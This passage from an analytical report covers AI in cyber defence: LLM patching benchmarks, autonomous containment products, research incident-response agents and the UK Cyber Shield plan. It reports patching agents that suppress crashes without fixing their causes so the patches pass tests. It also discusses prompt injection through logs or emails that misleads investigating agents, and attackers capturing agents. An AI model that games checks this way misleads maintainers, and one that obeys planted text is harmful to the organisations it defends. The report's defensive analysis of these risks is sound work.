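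Some of these patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For example, an agent would respond to an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One that was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder also rewrote the archive's internal links, when it should only have checked them. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the result. Nobody has measured how much each precaution contributed.

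Newer models still write patches that stop a crash but fail stricter tests. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an existing benchmark, but cautions that the model may have memorised the published fixes and that a patch can pass by suppressing the crash. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, 2026) checked patches for 112 real bugs against the tests that the original developers had written for their own fixes. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). One patch for a PHP bug rejected any unusual input and passed all of the project's existing tests, although it broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The developers' tests also failed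 at least one correct patch because of a clash between test files.

The most pessimistic figures come from the password-manager company 1Password. Its study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), tested two 2026 models on six complex flaws. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour, and about 54% left it open, added a new one or did both. Trail of Bits objected that some of the prompts had recommended the wrong fix or forbidden testing, and calculated that 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the task. The criticism of the prompts is fair, but the other studies warn that blocking one known exploit is a weak test.

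Flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* also criticised the study for never measuring how often people get such fixes right. In the two cases where anyone could check, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that human review doesn't guarantee a correct fix either.

Reviewing a machine-written patch also has to take less work than writing one by hand. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for complex flaws it often does not, because a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could have written one. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. For maintainers like these, a reliable report of the flaw may be more useful than a machine-written patch.

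## Commercial security products that block attacks automatically

Some commercial security products respond to intrusions by isolating a computer, suspending an account or blocking a connection without asking anyone first. They leave most of the remaining work to people. Because these products work on live networks, staff may notice a mistake only after it has cut off a colleague's laptop, whereas a maintainer can reject a bad patch before anyone runs it.

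### Playbooks in use

Companies usually run playbooks on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software. An engineer chooses the alert that starts the playbook, the checks that follow and the action for each result. When the playbook runs, the software sends commands to the firewall, the mail system or the account directory. The engineer can add a pause for approval at any step, so the same playbook can run with or without human approval.

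*Active Response*, a guide by the security company Field Effect to its own service, describes how the service handles a new rule that hides or forwards incoming mail, a common sign that someone has taken over a mailbox. The service checks how the user logged in and what the rule does, and treats the case as more serious if the rule concerns financial information. It locks the account, ends all its sessions and deletes the rule once an analyst confirms. It cannot take these actions if the alert concerns a computer without Field Effect's software.

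People also start many playbooks themselves. IBM's *Darktrace* describes a connector that opens a case in IBM's response platform when Darktrace's monitoring product raises an alert. Staff then run playbooks on that case.

A playbook that reacts to a single alert will often be wrong, because attacks are rare and harmless oddities are common. Suppose that on a given day one laptop in 10,000 is under attack, and a detector flags every attacked laptop but also one healthy laptop in 1,000. Only about 9% of the flagged laptops are under attack. If the software acts only when a second, equally accurate detector also flags the laptop, and the two detectors' errors are independent, the share rises to about 99%. The gain is smaller in practice, because real detectors miss some attacks and often share the same errors, but it is the main reason for combining signals before acting.

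### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's security suite, Defender, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Its models include neural networks, decision trees and small language models.

| Action | Effect |
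|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks the address of a device that Defender does not manage |
| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts a compromised computer off from nearly everything except Microsoft's security services |
| Disable user | Suspends a compromised account |
| Contain user | Restricts an account's logins, file access and connections on protected devices, but leaves the account itself enabled |

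**Confidence.** Microsoft says that it keeps confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from customers' networks. By confidence it means precision, the share of detections that are correct:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

For comparison, fewer than half of KEEP's Restore actions in the CAGE simulator targeted an infected machine. Microsoft runs each new detector in an audit mode, then releases it gradually, and its experts review the results.

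At 99% precision, 10,000 containments would include about 100 mistakes. Microsoft calculates the figure itself, from incidents that its own systems and experts have classified. The figure is an overall one, so it may not hold for a company whose administrators regularly do things that look like an attack. Precision also doesn't count the attacks that Defender misses, so a detector can reach 99% by acting only on the most obvious cases.

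Customers can exempt particular accounts, device groups and IP addresses, though Microsoft advises against it. To switch the feature off completely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

Microsoft's documentation does not make clear whether customers can require approval before automatic attack disruption acts. *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists a "semi" automation level at which all remediation actions need approval. But Microsoft's setup guide says that attack disruption still runs without manual approval on devices set to "semi", and that only the "no automated response" level exempts them. This may be because the approval rule covers the clean-up of files but not containment. An administrator who read only the first document could easily believe that a person would approve each isolation.

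Staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page, but Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first because the attacker may still be active. Isolation also expires automatically, to limit harm to the business. It cannot replace an analyst, because a machine that nobody cleans in time reconnects with the malware still on it.

Other automation can also undo a response. Some companies run a script that checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft cautions that it could re-enable an account Defender has just disabled.

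An undated Microsoft post describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more malware. Microsoft Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert. It spent 102 seconds analysing the alerts and choosing a response, 14 starting it and 12 carrying it out. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

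The 128 seconds is much shorter than the average time a criminal intruder takes to reach a second machine, but longer than the fastest time on record. It also leaves out any time before the first alert. Microsoft chose this case to promote a new feature, and one success doesn't show how often the feature works.

### Darktrace's autonomous response

Software from the British company Darktrace learns what each device usually does, compares the device with similar ones and reacts to unusual behaviour. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but a legitimate change, such as a company moving its files to a new server, can look just as unusual.

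Darktrace lists responses of increasing severity. The mildest blocks one kind of connection, for example all outgoing file transfers on one port. A stronger one restricts a device to its own normal activity or that of its group, so an employee could keep using email while the computer cannot connect to a server it has never contacted. The strongest blocks all traffic or quarantines the device. The software can also send commands to other companies' firewalls and to Defender. The response depends on the type of alert and how serious the threat appears, but Darktrace gives no minimum confidence comparable to Microsoft's 99%.

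Customers can limit the responses to certain hours, devices or events. They can also choose "human confirmation mode", in which staff must approve each action. Darktrace calls this a starter mode and says many organisations switch to full autonomy within weeks. Staff can order or reverse a response. Cisco's *Darktrace /NETWORK*, a list of commands for a connected product, includes one to execute a response and another to clear it.

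Darktrace uses an older case to argue against confirmation mode. Malware called XorDDoS infected a customer's device early one morning, before staff were online. The software was waiting for approval, so the device stayed connected until someone quarantined it a few hours later. By then it had made hundreds of thousands of attempts to reach the attackers' servers. Darktrace says that in fully autonomous mode the software would have blocked the device's outgoing connections for an hour. This is a good argument for letting software act without approval at night, but a company could do that and still require approval during office hours.

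A more recent attack was hard to recognise from behaviour at first. In October 2026, Darktrace observed an intruder using a stolen account to list passwords and keys in a customer's Azure cloud, which administrators and ordinary scripts also do. The activity was clearly malicious only when analysts looked at the whole sequence of actions, and by then the intruder's access was spreading. A system that acted on the first step would have disrupted a lot of legitimate work, but one that waited for near certainty would have acted late.

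Darktrace's performance figures are less informative than Microsoft's because they don't show how many of the automatic responses were correct. Darktrace says that 85% of its customers use detection and autonomous response together, and that the software responded by itself to 58% of incidents at one American municipality, saving 4,316 hours of manual work.

### How far security teams let tools act alone

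Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that security teams want a person to approve actions. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders and practitioners about how much autonomy AI had in their security operations centres. Of the respondents, 14% said it could take some remediation actions independently, 70% said it needed human approval and 13% said it only made recommendations. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are.

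A survey by the training organisation SANS is consistent with this. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports 536 responses from organisations that were using or planning to use AI. Of those using it for security, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous. Asked which AI decisions they would trust without human involvement, 37% chose incident response but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. This is odd, because a good response depends on correctly judging that there is an attack.

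The respondents had reasons for caution. About two thirds said that an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. But Bromiley also found that only 17% formally tracked the false positive rate, so most of these teams could not say whether their tools were accurate enough to act alone.

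In a survey of 1,350 decision-makers, only 53% trusted AI even with narrowly defined actions such as blocking a malicious address at a firewall (SecurityInfoWatch, *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*). Their main worry was false positives, which were also the leading operational burden in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025). In a summary of SANS's findings on detection and response by the security company OPSWAT, 90% of teams used automated detection, but full automation stood at 13%.

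Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Darktrace and Arctic Wolf ran or commissioned their own surveys, a security company sponsored the SANS AI survey, and Bromiley works for another. Sellers of autonomous tools have an interest in presenting distrust as a problem to overcome, but no obvious reason to exaggerate it. In SANS's separate survey of 444 people who work in security operations, 79% used AI tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Many analysts evidently use AI on their own initiative, without rules for checking its output.

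The low figures for autonomy are also hard to reconcile with the products. Defender contains devices and accounts without approval unless a customer has exempted them, and most of Darktrace's customers have autonomous response installed. Some installations will be in confirmation mode, and the people surveyed may use other products. The surveys also measure what people believe about their tools, which can differ from how the tools are set up. Some respondents may not think of a built-in containment feature as AI acting alone.

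Microsoft's 99% figure has no independent check, because none of these surveys measured how often a product isolated the wrong machine. The closest independent measurement is the Swedish test of trained defenders, which covered research systems rather than commercial products.

Attackers can also cause false positives deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an intruder could imitate an attack convincingly enough that the defence locks the company out of its own systems. Precision measured on past incidents reflects little of this risk, because few past intruders were trying to trigger the response. Exempting the most important accounts limits the damage but leaves them without automatic protection.

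### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software caused one of the largest computer failures in history. No AI agent made any decisions in the incident. The update was a small file of new rules for recognising attacks, sent to Windows computers running Falcon. One rule used 21 inputs, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

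CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines crashed at every restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to go to them and delete the file by hand.

CrowdStrike's investigation found that its tests had missed the fault because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read that input. The company had also sent the file to all its customers at once. It later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

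The outage offers lessons for autonomous agents about privileges, updates and recovery. An agent needs deep access to a computer to stop an attacker's programs, and a fault in software with that access can stop everything else. If thousands of companies run the same agent, one bad update reaches all of them together, whereas an analyst's mistake usually affects one company. Releasing updates in stages limits how many companies a bad update reaches, and Microsoft says it releases new detectors this way. Requiring a person to approve each response action would not have prevented the outage, because Falcon was not responding to an attack. For the same reason, the outage does not show how often an agent would misjudge an attack.

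The outage also shows that an undo command works only if the computer can still receive it. Defender keeps an isolated computer connected to Microsoft's security services, so staff can release it remotely. An agent that rewrote system files or restored whole machines, as several of the research designs would, could break that connection.

### One containment step compared with a plan

Microsoft's software did slightly more than follow a playbook when it chose a response at QNET. It selected isolation because the attack involved only one computer and had not spread, and because the malicious code was already running. It then carried out the isolation as a fixed playbook and took no further part in the defence.

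NATO's AICA would have done much more, comparing whole sequences of actions, changing its plan if the attack continued and repairing the system itself. Microsoft's and Darktrace's products leave people to find the cause and do most of the repair. They therefore meet the need for speed much better than they make up for the shortage of experts, and they would be little help on a drone with no radio link, where nobody could finish the work.

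Predictive shielding, a Microsoft Defender feature still partly in preview, comes closer to planning, though it does not plan a long sequence of its own actions. It combines the attacker's observed activity with a map of the network to predict which accounts and machines the attacker will try next, and restricts them in advance. Because it restricts accounts that nobody has stolen yet, its mistakes are harder to count. If no attack follows, either the prediction was wrong or the restriction worked. Microsoft allows for this with a milder restriction that blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones open.

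Automatic action is acceptable in large part because the products' powers are narrow. When an attack is 99% likely to be real, responding automatically is worthwhile if waiting for an analyst would add more than about 1% of the harm the response itself would do. Isolating a laptop for an hour does little harm and staff can reverse it, whereas wiping a server does far more and staff may not be able to recover what was on it. Microsoft's newer product Perception coordinates teams of AI agents that investigate and repair as well as contain. Security staff approve its high-impact actions, as Darktrace noted when Microsoft released it in November 2026.

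## Language-model agents that plan and carry out incident response

A language-model agent can find the cause of an intrusion, plan a response to the whole attack and repair the damage, all of which containment products leave to people. For example, after an alert about password theft on a laptop, the agent reads the surrounding logs, suspects that an intruder controls the employee's account and checks the login records to test this. If the account has just logged in to a second laptop, the agent proposes isolating both laptops and resetting the password. It carries out the plan if it has permission, and revises it if suspicious logins continue.

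### How one agent plans a recovery

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent that follows this loop with a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters. They describe a recovery with six yes-or-no entries: whether the defender has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. A recovery starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The agent tries to get there at the lowest total cost,

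J = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …

where c(s, a) is the time that action a takes when the recovery is in state s.

In one of their examples, ransomware has infected a Windows XP server, which keeps contacting the attackers' control server. The example response has six steps, one for each entry. The defender first disconnects the server's network cable and blocks the attackers' address, then checks the network traffic for other infected machines, copies the hard drive as evidence, wipes it, moves every server to a modern operating system and restores the data from a backup. A plan like this still needs someone on site to disconnect the cable.

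At each point, the agent estimates which entries are complete, guesses the attacker's tactics and drafts three possible actions. For each action it simulates three complete recoveries and averages their costs:

Q(a) = (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) ÷ 3

The agent chooses the action with the lowest Q and predicts which alerts should follow. If the real alerts are very different, a larger model, GPT-5.2, generates another hypothesis about the attacker, and the agent plans again.

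Gao and colleagues tested the agent on recorded logs from four collections of attack data and did not run any plans on a real or simulated network. The agent's recoveries were up to 23% shorter than those planned by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with similar failure rates. Newer models have since overtaken these three general models. Part of the agent's advantage came from specialised training on 50,000 worked examples.

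The 23% saving is in penalty units, not minutes. Each action in the test counted as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. Disconnecting a cable therefore counted the same as replacing the operating system on every server. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its hypotheses, so it was grading plans it had influenced, although removing that help changed the results only modestly.

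A more serious limitation is that the model is instructed to treat every completed stage as permanent. The simulated recoveries therefore never include an intruder returning through a second infected computer, which is one of the main things a response plan has to prevent.

Human experts would be a better standard than another model. Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plan with those of 17 expert blue teams from Locked Shields 2025, a large NATO exercise in which all the teams received the same scenario and orders. The agent planned for the same scenario, and the study compared which systems it and the teams chose to defend first and how they divided people and resources among those systems. Sarjakivi concluded that the agent could speed up planning considerably but that people were still needed to deal with a complex situation.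 Nobody carried out the agent's plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether the plan would have kept the systems running as well as the experts' plans did.

### Defending a network without retraining

A policy trained in one simulator may need retraining if the company adds an office. Graph-based designs like KEEP reduce this problem, but someone still has to build a simulator that resembles the real network. Gao and colleagues point out that converting logs into numbers for such a policy discards useful meaning. A language model can process the logs as text, and its general training already includes a good deal of information about attacks.

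Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps as a network grows. They used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and split the defender's job in two. Every five steps, a planner chooses which part of the network to defend. At every step, an executor sets up a decoy there, isolates a machine or does nothing. Either job can go to a trained policy or to a language model with no training on the task. The researchers retrained the policies for each network size but used the same language models throughout.

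The first number in the table is the percentage of steps on which the attacker moved to another machine. The second is the percentage of steps on which the attacker disrupted a server, its final goal.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies for both | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, trained executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
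| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) for both | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

The best language models did far better than the trained policies, but only when they chose the individual actions as well as the plan. When a trained executor chose the actions on the largest network, three language models used as planners produced identical results to two decimal places, which suggests that the planner's choices hardly mattered there. On the smallest network, replacing only the planner with Llama-3.3-70B made the defence much worse. Extra security training did not reliably help, since Trendyol-70B, which had received it, lost almost all its advantage on the largest network.

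These results are encouraging but probably overstate the advantage. The trained policies may have been a weak baseline, since they did worse as the network grew even though each had trained on a network of the size it was tested on. All the runs used one scripted attacker and one random seed. More importantly, none of the study's three measures counts healthy machines that the defender isolated. The reward penalises such mistakes, but the results table omits it. An agent that isolated all 15 machines on the smallest network would stop the attacker but also halt the business, and the three measures wouldn't count that disruption. The Swedish test of trained defenders found this kind of harm once it counted disruption.

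Castro and colleagues had already tried language models as CAGE 4 defenders in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), some of them in teams with trained agents. That work also used a simulation. CAGE 4 discards orders given while an agent is busy, so the scores depend partly on those lost orders as well as on the quality of the models' decisions.

### Tests on real machines

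Two studies used emulation, running real operating systems and programs on test networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent attacked a network while others defended it. The defenders could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond to them. The attacker took over every machine in some scenarios without defenders, but adding them reduced its success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario.

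The defender did best on two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, where the attacker went from capturing every target to capturing none. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from controlling 16 machines to controlling none. An office network was harder to defend. The defender there, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

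A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the office network ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of machines it was supposed to defend. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The smaller model failed because it made poor decisions after detecting the attack, and an alerting tool with a competent analyst might have done better.

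*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) covers a slower part of incident response, changing a network after an attack so that the same attack fails next time. The test networks ran the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. One agent suggests a change, a second translates it into device commands, and a third reviews the commands and sends mistakes back. The system then repeats the original attack. A change counts as a success if it stops at least one more step of the attack and the attacked machine can still reach both the local network and the internet.

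All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini. Across 1,782 attempts in three versions of the system, the full team succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a single agent doing all three jobs. About three quarters of the improvement came from dividing the jobs, and the rest came from the reviews. But the reviews also made the changes more disruptive, reducing the share that preserved both connections from 94.3% to 88.0%.

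The team costs more per attempt, at $0.47 and 124 seconds against $0.09 and 60 seconds for the single agent. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost of one working change:

| | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.47 ÷ 0.467 ≈ $1.01 | 124 ÷ 0.467 ≈ 266 seconds |
| Single agent | 0.09 ÷ 0.107 ≈ $0.84 | 60 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 561 seconds |

The single agent therefore costs slightly less per working change, but it takes twice as long. It is also less dependable, finding no working change in 22% of its runs of up to ten attempts, compared with 2% for the team. Both cost far less than the weeks of expert work that Frydman and colleagues say such a change typically takes. However, they did not compare their system with security engineers, and their attacker never adapted to the new defences. Combining several successful changes stopped only about half of the attack steps.

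None of these experiments put an agent in charge of a working organisation's network.

### Plausible mistakes, varying answers and delay

Gao and colleagues name two common faults of language-model agents. One is hallucination, where the model produces an action that seems reasonable but is wrong for the situation. The other is losing track of earlier findings as new ones fill the model's working context, so later steps contradict earlier ones.

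COHORT's firewall rules show how hard the first fault can be to spot. Only 5.8% of the 139 attempts to filter traffic at network devices succeeded, compared with 63.3% of the attempts to harden the machines. Many of the failed rules were correctly written and followed standard practice, but the agents had put them on a device that the attack traffic never crossed, or below a rule that already allowed the traffic. The reviewing agent approved such rules because their text contained no mistakes. Only repeating the attack exposed the failure, and a company cannot do that on its live network during an incident.

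Gao and colleagues' agent tries to filter out hallucinated actions by simulating their consequences. This works if a bad action makes recovery visibly longer, but the same model proposes the action and predicts its effects, so one error can distort both. The model also predicted alerts less accurately during normal activity, with an F1 score of 0.57, than during the four most common attack patterns, where it scored between 0.74 and 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed alerts and false predictions. A mismatch between predicted and real alerts is therefore an unreliable signal during normal activity.

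A language-model agent is harder to test than a playbook because it may draft a different plan each time the same alert arrives. COHORT's tests repeated the attack in exactly the same way, so differences between runs on the same network came from the model alone. An agent that passes one trial may fail the next, and a manager would need many trials of the same incident to know how often it goes wrong. Doppalapudi and colleagues reduced the randomness of their models' answers, but with only one random seed they could not measure how much the results would vary.

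Planning also takes time. Gao and colleagues' agent needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to plan five actions, simulating nine recoveries for each decision. If it considered ten actions at each decision and simulated each action ten times, planning would take nearly four hours. Criminal intruders reach a second machine in 29 minutes on average, so a 20-minute plan would often leave little time to act before the attack spread. Faster hardware and better software will shorten the delay. For now, a fixed containment step is the better first response, and the agent can plan the rest while the infected machine is isolated.

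This agent would also be of limited use on the vehicles NATO's researchers had in mind, which are cut off from outside networks. Its main model is small enough to run locally, but the agent relies on GPT-5.2, accessed over the internet, to correct its hypotheses.

### What companies had put into use

By late 2026 companies could buy language-model agents for investigation, but these mostly left the response to people. Microsoft's Perception went on general sale on 17 November. Microsoft (2026) divides it into red agents that look for ways to break in, blue agents that investigate attacks and green agents that coordinate repairs. According to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026), the general release included four blue agents and one reconnaissance agent, while a feature for shielding vulnerable systems was still in preview.

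The Triage Agent decides whether an alert is a real threat and explains its reasoning. For serious cases, the Attack Investigation Agent searches records from computers, accounts, email and cloud services, including activity that raised no alert. It reconstructs the order of events, identifies what the attacker controls and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. Customers can set both agents to start automatically, which means much of the investigation may be finished before an analyst opens the alert. Security teams approve critical actions.

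Microsoft states that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical customer's queue. That figure includes every alert on which the agent reaches a verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. The certification company TÜV SÜD, an early customer, gave a fairly modest endorsement, describing the agent's analyses as a "helpful foundation" for its analysts' decisions.

Microsoft gives Defender's automatic attack disruption more freedom than its language-model agents. Microsoft says this older, simpler feature contains tens of thousands of attacks a month, and quotes a confidence level of 99.99% for it, above the 99% minimum in its documentation. The difference in freedom makes sense because staff can test a single containment step on thousands of past incidents, whereas a plan that a model composes for one incident has no such record.

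### An architecture that keeps decisions outside the model

Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026), a post by one of the company's employees, proposes a reference architecture for combining such agents with fixed controls. The Autonomous Cyber Defense Framework is a conceptual design, and the post states that it is neither a Microsoft product nor an official framework. It has five stages:

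1. Observe: collect signals from computers, accounts, networks and cloud services.
2. Orient: combine related events into one incident and add information about the affected machines and people.
3. Decide: score the risk with fixed rules, using the agents' analysis as evidence.
4. Act: carry out only responses on an approved list, with the fewest permissions that will do the job.
5. Learn: record the decision, any approval and the result.

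The loop resembles the one in NATO's AICA, but AICA's agent chooses the response itself, whereas the language model here only investigates and recommends. If the model concludes that an administrator's account has been stolen and recommends disabling it, a separate program checks whether the action is on the approved list and how important the account is. The program then either allows the action or refers it to a person. The model cannot change those rules, however high its confidence in the recommendation.

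This limits the damage from a hallucinated action, but it also gives up some of the flexibility that makes an agent better than a playbook, because people have to write the approved list beforehand and a novel response that isn't on it has to wait for them. The design also depends on good data. If login records are missing or nobody has recorded which servers matter, the agent may give "a precise answer to the wrong question". The post advises companies to start with simulated data and to measure unsafe actions as well as security benefits.

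### Misleading an agent or taking it over

Language models do not reliably distinguish information from instructions, so text that an intruder plants in a log, an email or a file name could influence an investigating agent's actions. The post treats all such material, including messages from other agents, as potentially hostile. Its fixed rules are meant to stop a hidden instruction from making an agent isolate a device or disable an account.

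Rules about actions offer less protection when the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. If misleading text persuades a triage agent that a real alert is harmless, no action reaches the approval stage and an analyst may never look at the case. This matters more as agents come to judge most of the alerts. A company can reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of dismissed alerts and by keeping conventional detection rules that raise an alarm regardless of such text. The architecture keeps these rules for conditions where detection must be explainable and repeatable.

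An attacker who takes control of an agent gains whatever access it has. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' arrangements, a single defending agent had full administrative control of every machine on the network. It could apply one security policy everywhere at once, but an intruder who captured it would also control every machine. Giving each machine its own agent would contain the damage better but require running many more agents. Test systems need protection too. A routine COHORT run exposed a known weakness that can let a program escape from its container, and Frydman and colleagues concluded that safe use requires both an isolated test network and human review of each change.

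The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used the company's own AI tools, a tampered developer download and a fake recruitment process to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) links the theft to employees who used AI to write software. No defence agent is known to have been hijacked, but the case shows that attackers will use an internal AI tool if it brings them closer to valuable systems. A defence agent with administrator rights across a network would bring them closer than most such tools.

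## The United Kingdom's plan for a national Cyber Shield

In 2026 the British government announced Cyber Shield, a plan to put defence agents into many organisations and have them work together to protect the country's essential services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

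The agencies released the idea in stages. Computer Weekly reported that security minister Dan Jarvis told the NCSC's annual conference in April that buying "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. On 27 May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced in a lecture that the agency had a blueprint for a national system. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reported hopes that it would be running within five years. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, gave more detail on 7 July. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* has the fullest account of his text.

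The NCSC's main argument for the Cyber Shield was speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agency said that AI had cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes and that fully autonomous attacks would follow. Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, pointed out that the NCSC had not yet detected a fully autonomous attack. Its plan came two months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that it reported in November.

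### Red, blue and federated agents

Cyber Shield's red agents work for the defender, unlike those in the CAGE simulator, which play the attacker. They probe the organisation's live systems for weaknesses, as a human penetration tester would. Blue agents watch the same systems, contain breaches and repair the damage. For example, if a red agent found an administrator's login page open to the internet, a blue agent might restrict access to the page until staff fixed the configuration. The NCSC wants the agents to start by identifying weaknesses and threats and move on to automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

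The agents would be federated: each organisation would control its own, and they would cooperate through shared "trust infrastructure". This presumably includes a way for agents to verify each other's identity. Haigh described agents working within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. Separate control limits what an intruder gains by capturing one agent, and a company doesn't have to give a government agency administrator rights over its network.

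Published accounts of the plan differ on who would control a national operation. Futurescot describes agents that stay under each organisation's control while they cooperate in national operations. Computer Weekly describes agents that could either run such operations on behalf of the UK or work under an individual organisation's authority. The difference would matter if the NCSC wanted to block an internet domain nationwide that one company needed to do business.

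### From one organisation's alert to another's response

Suppose an intruder logs in to a water company's systems with a stolen password, and an infected computer there starts contacting an unfamiliar domain. The July plan outlines each of the following steps, but the published accounts leave much unspecified.

| Step | What the plan includes | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| The water company's agent detects the intrusion | Blue agents that detect breaches in real time | Which records the agent may read and how certain it must be |
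| It isolates the infected computer | Containment within limits set by owners or regulators | Which actions need a person's approval |
| It warns other organisations | Sharing of insights across organisational boundaries | What a warning contains, who receives it and whether sharing is compulsory |
| A hospital's agent checks the warning | Secure cooperation between agents | Who issues the agents' identities, and how the others find out that an attacker controls one of them |
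| The hospital's agent looks for the same intruder and blocks the domain | Containment based on what other agents have learned | Whether the hospital can refuse, and who is liable if the block disrupts its work |
| The block goes nationwide | Automated blocking of known malicious domains | Who orders the block and how quickly anyone can reverse it |

The fourth step is the easiest to abuse. An attacker who controlled the water company's agent could send a false warning about a domain belonging to a hospital's supplier. The warning would carry a valid identity, so authentication alone would not expose it. The hospital's agent would need evidence it could check itself, such as traffic to the domain in its own records.

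Even an honest warning needs stronger evidence when other organisations act on it. Let p be the probability that the domain is malicious, L the harm that a block prevents at an organisation under attack, and C the harm of blocking a legitimate domain. The water company should block the domain when pL > (1 − p)C. If the attackers are targeting only a fraction q of the other organisations, each of those should block it when

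pqL > (1 − p)C

If L is 100 times C, the water company should act on a suspicion of 1%. If the attackers are targeting one organisation in 100, the others should wait until p is above 50%. A national system therefore needs a stricter rule for spreading a block than for making one locally. The formula also assumes that the harm of each wrong block is separate, which is not true when many organisations fail at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage. If every hospital loses the same supplier at the same time, none can borrow from another.

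### The plan's own conditions

Haigh named six functions that a national shield would need:

1. Reliable and explainable agents, which users can trust to make significant changes to live systems safely.
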